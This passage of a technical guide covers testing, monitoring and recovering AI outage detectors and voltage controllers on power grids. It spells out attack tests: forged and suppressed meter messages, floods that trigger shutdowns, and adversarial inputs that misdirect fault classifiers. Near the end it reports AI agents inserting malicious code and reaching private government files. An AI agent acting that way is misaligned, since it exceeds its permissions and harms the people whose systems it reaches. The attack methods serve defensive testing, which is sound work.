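- It blocks the report if only one customer on a transformer has sent a last gasp, and passes on no more than two reports per transformer.
- If too many messages queue up, the connection shuts itself down. Staff can also switch it off by hand before a big storm.

These filters worked well on calm days, when about 20% of outages were resolved without any customer calling. Polling also helped by showing that, in at least 20% of single-customer outages in a typical month, the voltage at the meter was good and the trouble was inside the customer's premises.

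The delays matter more for switching. If they run one after the other, a last-gasp report reaches the outage system at least 3 minutes and 25 seconds after the power fails. FLISR can finish in about a minute, so it can't wait for the meters and has to find the fault with its own line sensors. The meters can still confirm afterwards that the right customers have power.

A tester can also design attacks around the filters. Two forged messages from the same transformer would pass the single-customer rule. A flood of forged messages might trigger the automatic shutdown, hiding real outages across the whole territory without blocking any real messages. Oncor was already raising the meter system's capacity from hundreds of messages a second to between 5,000 and 7,000. EPRI found that some utilities now adjust the outage analysis during a flood instead of turning it off, so an attacker would gain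 less from causing one.

### Learned detectors with missing or noisy data

Researchers have tested learned fault models on missing data more often than on false data. In *Robustness Evaluation of Machine Learning Models for Fault Classification and Localization*, Oelhaf, Pashaei and colleagues (2025) simulated 9,022 short circuits on a 90,000-volt network with double lines. One neural network identified the type of fault and another estimated its position along the line. The table shows the results for fault type as F1 scores, which account for both misses and false alarms. A perfect score is 1.

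| Missing data | Fault type (F1) | Average location error, % of line length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 7.8 |
| All voltages | 0.99 | 13.4 |
| All currents | 0.99 | 20.6 |
| One of the three phases | 0.85 to 0.87 | About 9.8 |
| Everything from the central substation | About 0.99 | 15.9 |

On a 20 km line, losing the current readings would raise the average error in locating a fault from about 1.6 km to 4.1 km. A utility that tested only how well the fault type was identified would miss this, because that score barely changed. Gaps of up to 40 milliseconds in the data did little harm to either model. Oelhaf and colleagues used one simulated network and tested missing data but not false data.

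Distribution feeders are harder because they have few sensors. In *Robustness of Spatio-temporal Graph Neural Networks for Fault Location*, Karabulut, Manna and Develder (2026) placed sensors on only some buses of the simulated 123-bus feeder. Models given the connections between sensors scored up to 11 percentage points higher than one given only each sensor's readings over time. Their results varied by up to 1.4% between training runs, compared with 7.5% for the other model. Leaving out the buses without sensors improved the score by up to 11 points over filling them with zeros, which is further evidence against using zero for a missing reading.

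Noise reduces accuracy more when the fault is faint. In *Assessing the Generalization of Graph Neural Networks for Fault Location* (2026), some simulated faults lowered the voltage by as little as 1 volt. With noise at 50 dB, about 0.3% of the signal, every model got worse, and one that used the network's layout but had no memory of earlier readings fell to an F1 of around 74%. On a 2,400-volt measurement, 0.3% is about 8 volts, which could hide a 1-volt drop.

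A good score on clean data doesn't predict which model will perform well when the data is degraded. *A Standardized Framework for Machine Learning in Power System Protection* (2026) found that one fault classifier's score fell from 0.74 to 0.27 under extreme noise, while another's stayed above 0.95 under every disturbance tested. The ranking of the two kinds of model reversed when the task was locating faults, so a utility has to test the model it is buying on the task that model will do.

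### Learned detectors under attack

Published attacks on outage detectors are scarce. The nearest evidence comes from models that classify faults using voltage measurements.

*Machine-learned Adversarial Attacks against Fault Prediction Systems in Smart Electrical Grids* (Ardito, Deldjoo and colleagues, 2023) tested attacks on a neural network that identifies which of four zones on a feeder has a fault. The data were 3,872 samples from a simulated 13-node feeder with 11 types of short circuit. The attacker had a full copy of the model and used gradient methods like those in the voltage tests.

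Without an attack, the model identified the correct zone 71% of the time. When the attacker could change each input by up to 0.04, the strongest attack cut that to 16%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Random noise had much less effect. The accuracy of a second model, which classifies the type of short circuit, fell from 46% to as low as 5%. An attacker can also aim for a particular wrong answer. Ardito and colleagues give the example of an attack that sends repair crews to zone 3 when the fault is in zone 2.

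The size of the drop should be read with some caution. The model was already wrong 29% of the time. The attacker also altered quantities calculated from the voltage signals, such as their average and spread, and it isn't clear that tampering with a real meter could produce the same changes. No checks screened the measurements before they reached the model, although *Attack on Grid Event Cause Analysis* (2019) describes small changes to voltage or current data designed to get past residual tests as well.

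Unlike the backdoor attacks on fault models described earlier, which needed tampered training data, this attack needs only the finished model and access to its inputs. Neither kind of study tested forged or suppressed last-gasp messages or faked customer calls, which are the easiest ways to deceive a detector that relies on meters, so the utility will have to run those tests itself.

### Why most alarms can be false

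Suppose a utility divides its network into 1,000 line sections and a classifier checks each one for an outage every 15 minutes. That makes 96,000 decisions a day. On a calm day, two of them concern a real outage. The classifier detects 99% of real outages (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 0.1% of healthy cases (its false-positive rate).

True alarms: 2 × 0.99 = 1.98

False alarms: 95,998 × 0.001 ≈ 96

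Share of alarms that are right: 1.98 / (1.98 + 96) ≈ 2%

If each false alarm took a crew an hour, the utility would need 12 crews working eight-hour shifts to visit streets with no outage. Dispatchers would soon ignore the classifier, including the two alarms that were right. For reasons like this, CISA tells owners to compare false positives with the base rate of true positives. A vendor's accuracy figure is misleading here, since a detector that never raised an alarm would be right in 99.998% of these decisions. *Outage Detection in Partially Observable Distribution Systems using Smart Meters* (2019) notes that the rarity of outages also makes training difficult, because there are so few examples to learn from.

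Now suppose the utility acts only if line sensors also indicate an outage. The sensors have a sensitivity of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%, and their errors are independent of the classifier's.

True alarms: 1.98 × 0.95 = 1.88

False alarms: 96 × 0.01 = 0.96

Share of alarms that are right: 1.88 / (1.88 + 0.96) ≈ 66%

Combining the classifier with the sensors removes 99% of the classifier's false alarms, even though the sensors alone are a worse detector. However, the combination misses more outages. At two outages a day, it would miss about 43 a year, compared with about seven for the classifier alone.

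A storm changes the balance. The table assumes 200 real outages in a day and, generously, the same error rates.

| Day | Rule | False alarms | Alarms that are right | Outages missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm, 2 outages | Classifier alone | 96 | 2% | 0.02 |
| Calm, 2 outages | Classifier and line sensors | 1 | 66% | 0.12 |
| Storm, 200 outages | Classifier alone | 96 | 67% | 2 |
| Storm, 200 outages | Classifier and line sensors | 1 | Over 99% | 12 |

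An unconfirmed alarm is hardly worth a dispatcher's time on a calm day. During a storm, two in three unconfirmed alarms are correct, so hiding them would leave ten more groups of customers waiting. The utility can show dispatchers unconfirmed alarms during storms and still require confirmation before any switching.

### When two sources are really one

The gain from 2% to 66% assumes that the classifier and the line sensors make errors independently, so that the sensors wrongly confirm only 1% of the classifier's false alarms. If both sources use the same cellular network, and a fault there causes errors in both, the sensors might confirm 30% of those false alarms. That would leave 29 false alarms a day, and only 6% of alarms would be right. Engineers can check for this by counting how often the sensors agreed with the classifier's past false alarms. If the share is well above the sensors'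 usual 1%, the two sources have a common cause of error.

Last-gasp messages and meters' replies to polling usually pass through the same radio network and the same head-end system, the software that exchanges messages with the meters, so polling is usually not an independent check. An attacker who controls the head-end system can forge last gasps and then make the polled meters appear dead. Mandiant's test against an organization that controls smart meters, mentioned earlier, suggests that a determined intruder may gain that control.

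Suppose such an attacker fakes 20 outages on the calm day, and the utility confirms outages by polling, which has the same error rates as the line sensors. All 20 pass, because the attacker supplies both the original report and the reply to the poll. The alarms now consist of 1.88 real outages, 0.96 ordinary errors and 20 fakes, so about 8% are right. Every alarm is labeled "confirmed", so someone is more likely to act on it.

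Hiding an outage is even easier than faking one. If two sources must agree, the attacker only has to block one of them. A utility that requires agreement before it switches should therefore still show dispatchers a strong signal from either source, at least for hospitals and other sites where a missed outage could kill people.

Two sources count as independent if no single account, server, communications network or supplier could alter both. Breaker status, meter messages and customers' calls often meet this standard. An attacker can automate false calls, though, so the utility should match calls to real accounts and call some of the customers back. Sending a crew to look at the line takes longer, but the crew's report is much harder to fake.

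### A test protocol

The test needs a record of what really happened, usually from repair reports, and a copy of the detector that cannot reach any real switch. The copy connects to a simulated fault location, isolation and service restoration (FLISR) system, which records the actions it would have taken.

1. **Replay past storms and calm days.** Use storms that the developers did not train on, with every message at its original time.
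2. **Remove messages in blocks.** Take out everything from one radio collector, then one cellular tower, then one substation.
3. **Delay the data.** Hold meter messages back by 1, 5 and 30 minutes, deliver some in the wrong order, and freeze the breaker status at its last value.
4. **Corrupt the connection records.** Move 5% of the meters to the wrong transformer.
5. **Add coordinated false reports.** Forge last gasps from every meter behind a fuse, then add matching poll replies and calls. Repeat this during a real storm, when it is harder to notice.
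6. **Hide real outages.** Suppress the last gasps and return false "power on" replies.
7. **Flood the system.** Send enough messages to trigger any automatic shutdown, and check whether dispatchers find out.

Dropping messages in blocks matters because random losses are too easy for the detector to handle. If 35% of messages disappear at random, about 26 still arrive from the 40 meters behind a fuse, which is plenty. If the same share disappears because some collectors have failed, all 40 messages may arrive from the meters behind one fuse and none from those behind another.

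Testers should record the time from the fault to the alarm, the distance between the predicted and true locations, and every wrong switching action. They should report the worst cases as well as the averages, because averages don't show them. The criteria below are illustrative.

| Test | Detection time | Location | Switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm days | Within 5 minutes for 95% of outages | Correct fuse or switch in 90% | No wrong closing |
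| Past storms | Within 15 minutes for 90% | Correct fuse or switch in 75% | No wrong closing |
| One collector lost | No more than 10 minutes longer | No outage placed on a healthy feeder | No wrong closing |
| False reports from the metering system | Real outages elsewhere no more than 5 minutes later | Invented outages marked as unconfirmed | No switch moves |
| Real outage hidden in the metering system | Found from calls or line sensors within 30 minutes | Correct feeder | No wrong closing |

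Testers need many trials to support a claim of "no wrong closing." By the statistical rule used earlier, they need 3,000 independent faults without an error to claim, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below one in 1,000. Few utilities have that many well-documented faults, so most trials will be simulated, but real events are still worth including. PSRC's *Practical Applications of Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning in Power System Protection* (2023), by a working group of protection engineers, describes a disturbance classifier trained on 3,495 simulated events and tested on 81 real ones. Even a perfect score on 81 events would leave an error rate of up to 3.7% plausible.

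### Which outputs may operate a switch

Wrongly closing a switch is more dangerous than wrongly opening one, so closing a switch based on a detector's output should require stronger evidence than opening one. Keeping a switch open should require no evidence.

| Detector's output | What may happen automatically | What needs confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Possible outage, from one source | Poll the meters; add it to the dispatcher's list | Sending a crew on a calm day |
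| Outage behind a fuse, from two independent sources | Create a repair job | Nothing further, as no remote switching is involved |
| Possible damage on a section that FLISR is about to re-supply | Stop the switch from closing | Letting it close |
| Fault location that agrees with FLISR's own line sensors | FLISR proceeds by its fixed rules | Nothing further |
| Fault location that differs from the line sensors | Nothing | Any switching; an operator needs a crew's report or other independent evidence |
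| Power restored | Poll every meter on the section | Closing the job if any meter does not answer |

If the detector can stop a switch from closing, an attacker could prolong an outage with one false warning. A longer outage is better than energizing a fallen wire in the road, and an operator can overrule the detector after a crew has checked the line.

Conventional FLISR already has a useful safeguard. The equipment maker SEL describes a sequence in which FLISR starts to isolate the faulted section only after the relay upstream of the fault has tried to reclose and locked out. A detector should never be able to start that sequence alone. If meters report that a whole feeder has lost power while its breaker is closed and carrying normal current, the most likely explanations are a fault in the metering system or an attack on it, and FLISR should not operate any switches.

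The last row of the table covers nested outages, in which a second blown fuse keeps a few houses dark after the main line comes back. Oncor's systems check for these by comparing the customers who should have power with the meters that confirm it, and listing the exceptions. Someone forging "power on" replies could defeat that check as well, so a call from a customer whose lights are still off should always reopen the job.

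## Monitoring, changing and recovering the system in service

A release that passed every test can still go wrong later, because the grid, the sensors and the software around the model keep changing. The utility has to notice those changes and know which ones require new tests. It also needs a rehearsed procedure for taking the AI out of service and putting it back.

### What to record

CISA advises owners to log the inputs and outputs of every AI component. A voltage controller should record enough in each control cycle for an engineer to reconstruct the whole decision.

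| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Readings the policy received, with their times and labels | Far-end voltage 0.962 p.u., measured, 14:02:00 |
| Release in use | Release 3.2, with the hashes of its model and settings |
| Proposal | Regulator 7 from +1 to +2 |
| Decisions of the broker and command filter | Both accepted it |
| Command sent, and where it originated | Regulator 7 to +2, from the AI |
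| Result | Position +2 confirmed; voltage up 0.006 p.u. |
| Operator's action | None |

Logs can easily omit the origin of each command. In the broker design, every command reaches SCADA under the DMS's account, so investigators can't tell the AI's tap movements from those of the conventional volt/VAR program unless the DMS labels each command with its source. These labels also give the AI the distinct identity in the logs that CISA recommends. *Companies are failing to keep up with AI's sprawl* (Geller, 2026) reports a survey in which three-quarters of organizations admitted that they do not fully oversee the accounts their AI tools use.

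Storage is cheap enough to log everything. A feeder with 500 readings a minute produces 720,000 values a day, or about 4 GB a year at 16 bytes each. For rated systems on the bulk grid, CIP-007 requires utilities to keep security logs for 90 days where feasible, but thirteen months is a better minimum because it allows them to compare one winter with the next. The logs belong on the OT side, where no account from the AI zone can edit or delete them.

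Operators should not have to give a reason before they stop the AI, but a supervisor can ask for one at the end of the shift. An answer such as "It kept raising a voltage that was already fine" may be the first sign of a problem that no alarm has caught.

With good records, an engineer can also replay the model's decisions by feeding the logged readings into a clean copy of the approved release. If the policy has no random element, the copy should make the same proposals as those in the log. If it doesn't, someone may have replaced the model or edited the log. The engineer can also change one reading at a time to find which one led to a strange command. This partly makes up for the difficulty of explaining a neural network's decisions, which CISA warns can lengthen recovery.

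### Telling drift from sensor failure and attack

Drift is a gradual loss of accuracy as conditions move away from those in the training data, for example if electric cars shift a feeder's evening peak by an hour. Drift, a failing sensor and an attack can all produce a voltage that does not respond as expected, so engineers need other evidence to tell them apart.

| | Drift or a changed grid | Failing sensor | Attack on readings |
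|---|---|---|---|
| Usual start | Over weeks, or when crews switch a line | One meter sticks, jumps or becomes noisy | Several meters may shift together, often on one communications link |
| Independent meter | Agrees with the readings | Disagrees with one meter | Disagrees with every altered meter |
| First check | Recent switching and new connections | A handheld meter at the site | The values stored inside the meter, compared with those received |

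If the values stored in the meter differ from those the utility received, something changed them in transit. If they match but a handheld meter gives a different reading, the installed meter is faulty or someone has tampered with it. When the evidence is unclear, the utility should treat the problem as an attack, because a few days of conventional control do little harm.

Slow drift is hard to see in a single command but easier to see in an average over many. Suppose ordinary noise makes each voltage response differ from its prediction by about 0.002 p.u., and an outdated network model adds a steady error of 0.001 p.u. Averaged over 100 tap movements, the noise shrinks to 0.002 / √100 = 0.0002 p.u., and the steady error is five times as large.

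A rising rate of command-filter corrections is another useful warning, because it can appear while customers' voltage is still normal. The trigger described earlier, more than five corrections in an hour, catches a sudden failure but would miss a rise from four to 15 corrections a week.

CISA suggests spotting abnormal AI output with statistical process control, which flags values outside their usual spread. The same method can monitor the number of corrections. If a feeder averages four corrections a week and they occur independently, the standard deviation is √4 = 2, so a limit three standard deviations above the average is ten. The count would exceed ten by chance in about 0.3% of weeks. A utility with 200 such feeders would get a false alarm about every two weeks, or more often if corrections cluster, as they probably do.

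The correction rate may stay at zero throughout an attack that uses false readings, because those readings affect the filter as well as the policy. A sudden drop in the rate also needs an explanation, since someone may have loosened the filter's limits.

### Alarm thresholds and who acts

CISA lists false alarms among the risks of AI because they distract operators and lead to further mistakes. Most warnings should therefore go to engineers or security staff, and operators should receive only those they need to act on during their shift. The thresholds below are examples.

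| Signal | Threshold | Who acts, and how soon |
|---|---|---|
| Filter corrections | More than 10 a week on a feeder | Volt/VAR engineer, within two working days |
| Average error in predicted voltage change | Above 0.001 p.u. over 100 commands | Engineer who maintains the network model, within a week |
| Independent meter against the estimate | More than 0.01 p.u. apart for ten minutes | Operator stops the AI at once; security staff investigate |
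| Operator overrides | More than three a week on a feeder | Control-room supervisor and engineer, within a week |
| Model or settings hash | Any mismatch | Automatic fallback; on-call security staff, immediately |
| Proposal for a device not on the broker's list | One | Operator stops the AI at once; on-call security staff investigate |
| New outgoing connection from the AI zone | One | On-call security staff, within 15 minutes |

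A single proposal to open a breaker justifies an immediate response. The policy has no such output, so the message must have come from other software or an intruder.

### Changes that nobody requested

Utilities already have a process for controlling changes to their equipment, but a model can change without triggering it. For rated systems, the CIP-010 baseline records the operating system or firmware, installed software, open network ports and security patches. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* points out that a vendor can update a model, changing what an operator sees on screen, without altering anything in that baseline. If the model runs on the vendor's servers, the update changes nothing on the utility's machines.

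A controller that loads only signed releases closes this gap for models on the utility's premises. If a load forecast comes from a vendor's cloud, the utility can submit the same 200 stored cases every week and compare the forecasts. If the forecast for one recorded January evening was 4.1 MW last week and is 4.6 MW today, the vendor has changed something.

The table lists changes that should reopen approval and the evidence to keep for each, both taken from Ampyx Cyber. The suggested retests and the last row, which is for grid controllers, are additions.

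| Change | Evidence to keep | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Version, release notes, test results, rollback decision | The release checklist, attack tests and a parallel run |
| Accounts or permissions | Permissions before and after, and who approved them | The worst-command analysis and access tests |
| Connected data | Data-flow records and permitted destinations | Measurement checks, with the new source missing and then false |
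| Human approval point | Workflow settings and the approver's role | The decision on authority, and an attempt to bypass approval |
| New vendor feature | Notice terms, risk review and how to disable it | The inventory entry, and a test with the feature off |
| The grid itself | Updated network model | The simulator comparison, filter sensitivities and voltage tests |

A change on the grid can make an unchanged model unsafe. At midday, customers on the feeder with R = 0.02 and X = 0.04 draw P = 0.3 and Q = 0.1, and the substation voltage is 1.045 p.u. A new solar plant then adds 0.8 of real power, so P becomes −0.5.

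Before: 1.045 − (0.02 × 0.3 + 0.04 × 0.1) = 1.035

After: 1.045 − (0.02 × −0.5 + 0.04 × 0.1) = 1.051

When a new solar plant connects to a feeder, a voltage-control policy that learned to leave the transformer tap alone at midday can let the voltage exceed its limit. The utility approves the plant long before it starts up, so planners can schedule a retest of the policy in advance. Switching happens with much less notice. When crews connect part of a feeder to a neighboring one, the distribution management system should check whether the utility has tested the policy on that arrangement and turn the AI off if it has not.

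CISA also recommends continuously refining models with new operational data, after validating them in simulation. A voltage controller should not retrain in service, so its refinements should arrive as a series of tested releases, perhaps one each season.

### Staged release and rollback

After the retests, the new release runs in parallel with the old one, which stays in control. Over 30 days, their outputs might differ on 1,300 of 43,200 decisions, or 3%. Engineers can review a random sample of these differences, plus every case where the new release would raise a voltage already above 1.04 p.u.

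The new release could then control one feeder for two weeks, three feeders for two more weeks, and finally all 12. A problem in the first stage would affect only one feeder, and the other 11 would provide a comparison under the same weather.

The utility should write down the conditions for rollback before the first stage starts, for example that the new release's rate of filter corrections reaches twice the old one's. It should also test the rollback, because the old release may no longer work. It might not accept a new data format, or it might contain the security flaw that prompted the update. If a solar plant has connected since the update, the old model may be wrong for the feeder. It is safest to move to conventional control first, then decide whether the old release is still fit to use.

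This also solves the problem of urgent security patches. A patch for a serious flaw in the library that runs the model cannot wait for a month of parallel running. The utility can put the feeders on conventional control the same day, install the patch, and then test it for as long as necessary.

### What FERC's auditors found about AI tools

FERC staff looked at AI during their fiscal 2026 audits and reported on October 13, 2026. According to Ampyx Cyber, the staff found AI tools increasingly embedded in networks covered by the CIP standards. Utilities generally controlled the tools but managed their access differently. The audits are not public and covered only several companies, so they do not show how common the tools are across the industry.

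The staff linked the finding to three requirements of CIP-004-7, the standard on personnel and access. These requirements apply to high-impact systems and to medium-impact systems reachable from outside networks.

| Requirement | What the utility must do | What it could mean for an AI tool |
|---|---|---|
| R4 | Authorize access by need, check authorizations every quarter and review privileges at least every 15 calendar months | List what the tool can reach through each user's account |
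| R5 | Remove access when people leave or change jobs | Revoke the tool's tokens along with the person's account |
| R6 | Control access to sensitive information about rated systems | Stop the tool from reading network diagrams its user may see but has no need to share |

The right-hand column is an interpretation. The three requirements are mandatory whether or not AI is involved, and the report creates no new standard. According to the Ampyx Cyber account, the staff also recommended voluntary practices that go beyond the standards.

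FERC's examples of these tools, as Ampyx Cyber notes, are ChatGPT, Google Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot, general assistants that summarize documents and answer questions. Their main risk here is exposing information or inheriting a user's access. A voltage controller may have no access to documents but can move equipment, so a finding that utilities generally control their assistants is no evidence that they operate voltage controllers safely. An assistant could also act as a controller if someone gave it permission to submit or approve commands.

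### One incident, from suspicious commands to recovery

Suppose an attacker takes over a gateway that carries readings from 40 meters on one feeder. The true voltage is 1.03 p.u. on a mild afternoon. Starting at 13:00, the attacker lowers all 40 readings by 0.002 p.u. a minute until they are 0.07 p.u. too low. The readings still agree with one another and none jumps, so the checks pass.

The AI responds to readings that falsely show the voltage falling. It raises the tap at 13:35 and again at 13:45, then switches on a capacitor bank at 13:50. The command filter receives the same readings, so it corrects nothing. The two tap changes add 0.0125 per unit to the true voltage and the capacitor bank adds 0.02, raising it from 1.03 to 1.0625. At 13:52, after an independent meter has read above 1.05 for two minutes, the DMS stops the AI on that feeder.

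The operator removes the AI's authority over the feeder. Because the readings are in doubt, the local regulator and capacitor controllers take over. The operator also stops the AI on the other 11 feeders that use the same release and blocks the AI zone's connection to the broker. Nobody restarts or switches off the AI server, since that would erase evidence in its memory.

**Confirming the state of the equipment.** The control-room screen still shows 40 low voltages, and an operator who believed them might raise the tap by hand. A crew drives to the feeder, reads the position dial on the regulator and measures the voltage with a handheld meter. At 14:35 the crew reports that the voltage is 1.031 p.u., the tap is back at its original position and the capacitor bank is off. This confirms that the local controllers have undone the AI's changes and that the 40 meter readings are wrong.

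To preserve the evidence, security staff copy the memory and disks of the AI server, the broker and the gateway, and save the DMS and firewall logs. They record each clock's error and compute a hash of every copy. On a separate computer, they find that the model's hash matches the approved release and that a replay produces the same three commands. The policy therefore acted as trained, but on false readings. The gateway's log shows an unfamiliar login through a vendor's support link 24 days earlier.

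**Restoring a known good system.** The attacker may have reached other machines in those 24 days, so the utility first closes the support link and replaces the gateway's software, passwords and keys. It then rebuilds the AI server. Nightly backups kept for only 14 days would all date from after the intrusion. The server should instead load the signed release from an offline copy made when the utility approved it.

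Engineers run the restored release through the same test year as before, and it must reproduce its approved results. They mark all 24 days of readings from that gateway as suspect and keep them out of future training data and any calculation of the filter's sensitivities.

**The AI returns to service in stages.** It first runs for a week without authority over any feeder, then controls one feeder for a week with a limit of one tap step. If neither week reveals a problem, it controls three feeders for two more weeks before it returns to all 12. The heads of operations and security both approve each stage. There is little reason to rush, because if the AI prevents five hours of out-of-range voltage a year on each feeder, as in the earlier example, a 28-day delay adds about 23 minutes per feeder.

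### Reporting duties

One named person should handle the reports while others restore the system, because the deadlines are short and the definitions differ. For rated systems on the bulk grid, CIP-008-6 requires reports to CISA and the Electricity Information Sharing and Analysis Center (E-ISAC), the industry's channel for sharing threat information. Reports are due within one hour after the utility determines that an incident is reportable, or by the end of the next calendar day for an attempted compromise.

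The US Department of Energy has a separate form, OE-417, with a different reporting threshold. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* notes that utilities may also use that form for their CIP-008-6 reports. A proposed federal rule under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) would add another report, due within 24 to 72 hours depending on the type of incident.

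The incident above happened on a distribution feeder, so CIP-008-6 would probably not apply. The utility would still have to check OE-417 and its state's rules, and it should tell the vendor whose support link the attacker used. CISA also encourages voluntary sharing of information about AI incidents.

Utilities filed 16 reports under CIP-008-6 in its first four years, and none described an incident that met the standard's definition of reportable, according to Ampyx Cyber. This is weak evidence that attacks are rare, because the count also depends on what utilities detect and how they apply the definition. Ampyx Cyber suggests that confidentiality also hinders reporting, since the CIP standards may require utilities to protect the details that make a report useful. Staff should decide before an incident which details they can share and how to send them securely.

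### Regular drills

CIP-008 requires utilities with high- or medium-impact systems to test their incident response plans at least once every 15 calendar months, and a tabletop exercise counts as a test. Such an exercise can reveal that nobody knows who may stop the AI, but it can't show whether the stop button works. GRC Report's *Federal Review Finds Strengths & Weak Spots in Utility Cybersecurity Programs* describes a similar theme in FERC's audits, that written policies are not enough without evidence from real operations.

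A reasonable schedule adds short practical exercises:

| How often | Exercise | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Every month | Stop the AI on one feeder, on a different shift each time | Seconds until conventional control takes over |
| Every three months | Roll back to the previous release on the test system | Time taken; whether the old release still works |
| Every six months | Rebuild the AI server from offline copies | Hours taken; any missing file, key or password |
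| Every year | Work through a full incident with crews, security staff and the vendor | Time to detect it, stop the AI, confirm the equipment's state and send the first report |

Time to detection deserves the most attention. During cyber testing at the UK AI Security Institute, an AI agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. Ampyx Cyber reports that the institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. It also reports that OpenAI took about eight weeks to notice that one of its agents had gained access to private files on an Australian government website. Neither case involved a utility, but a utility will often have less insight into a vendor's AI than the vendor does.

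Operators on shift should therefore not be told when the yearly exercise begins. A tester can feed false readings to a parallel copy of the controller that cannot control the grid, and send the copy's alarms to the operators' normal screens. A supervisor who knows about the exercise must be present to stop it if a real fault occurs. Timing starts at the first false reading, so the result includes the time before anyone notices a problem.
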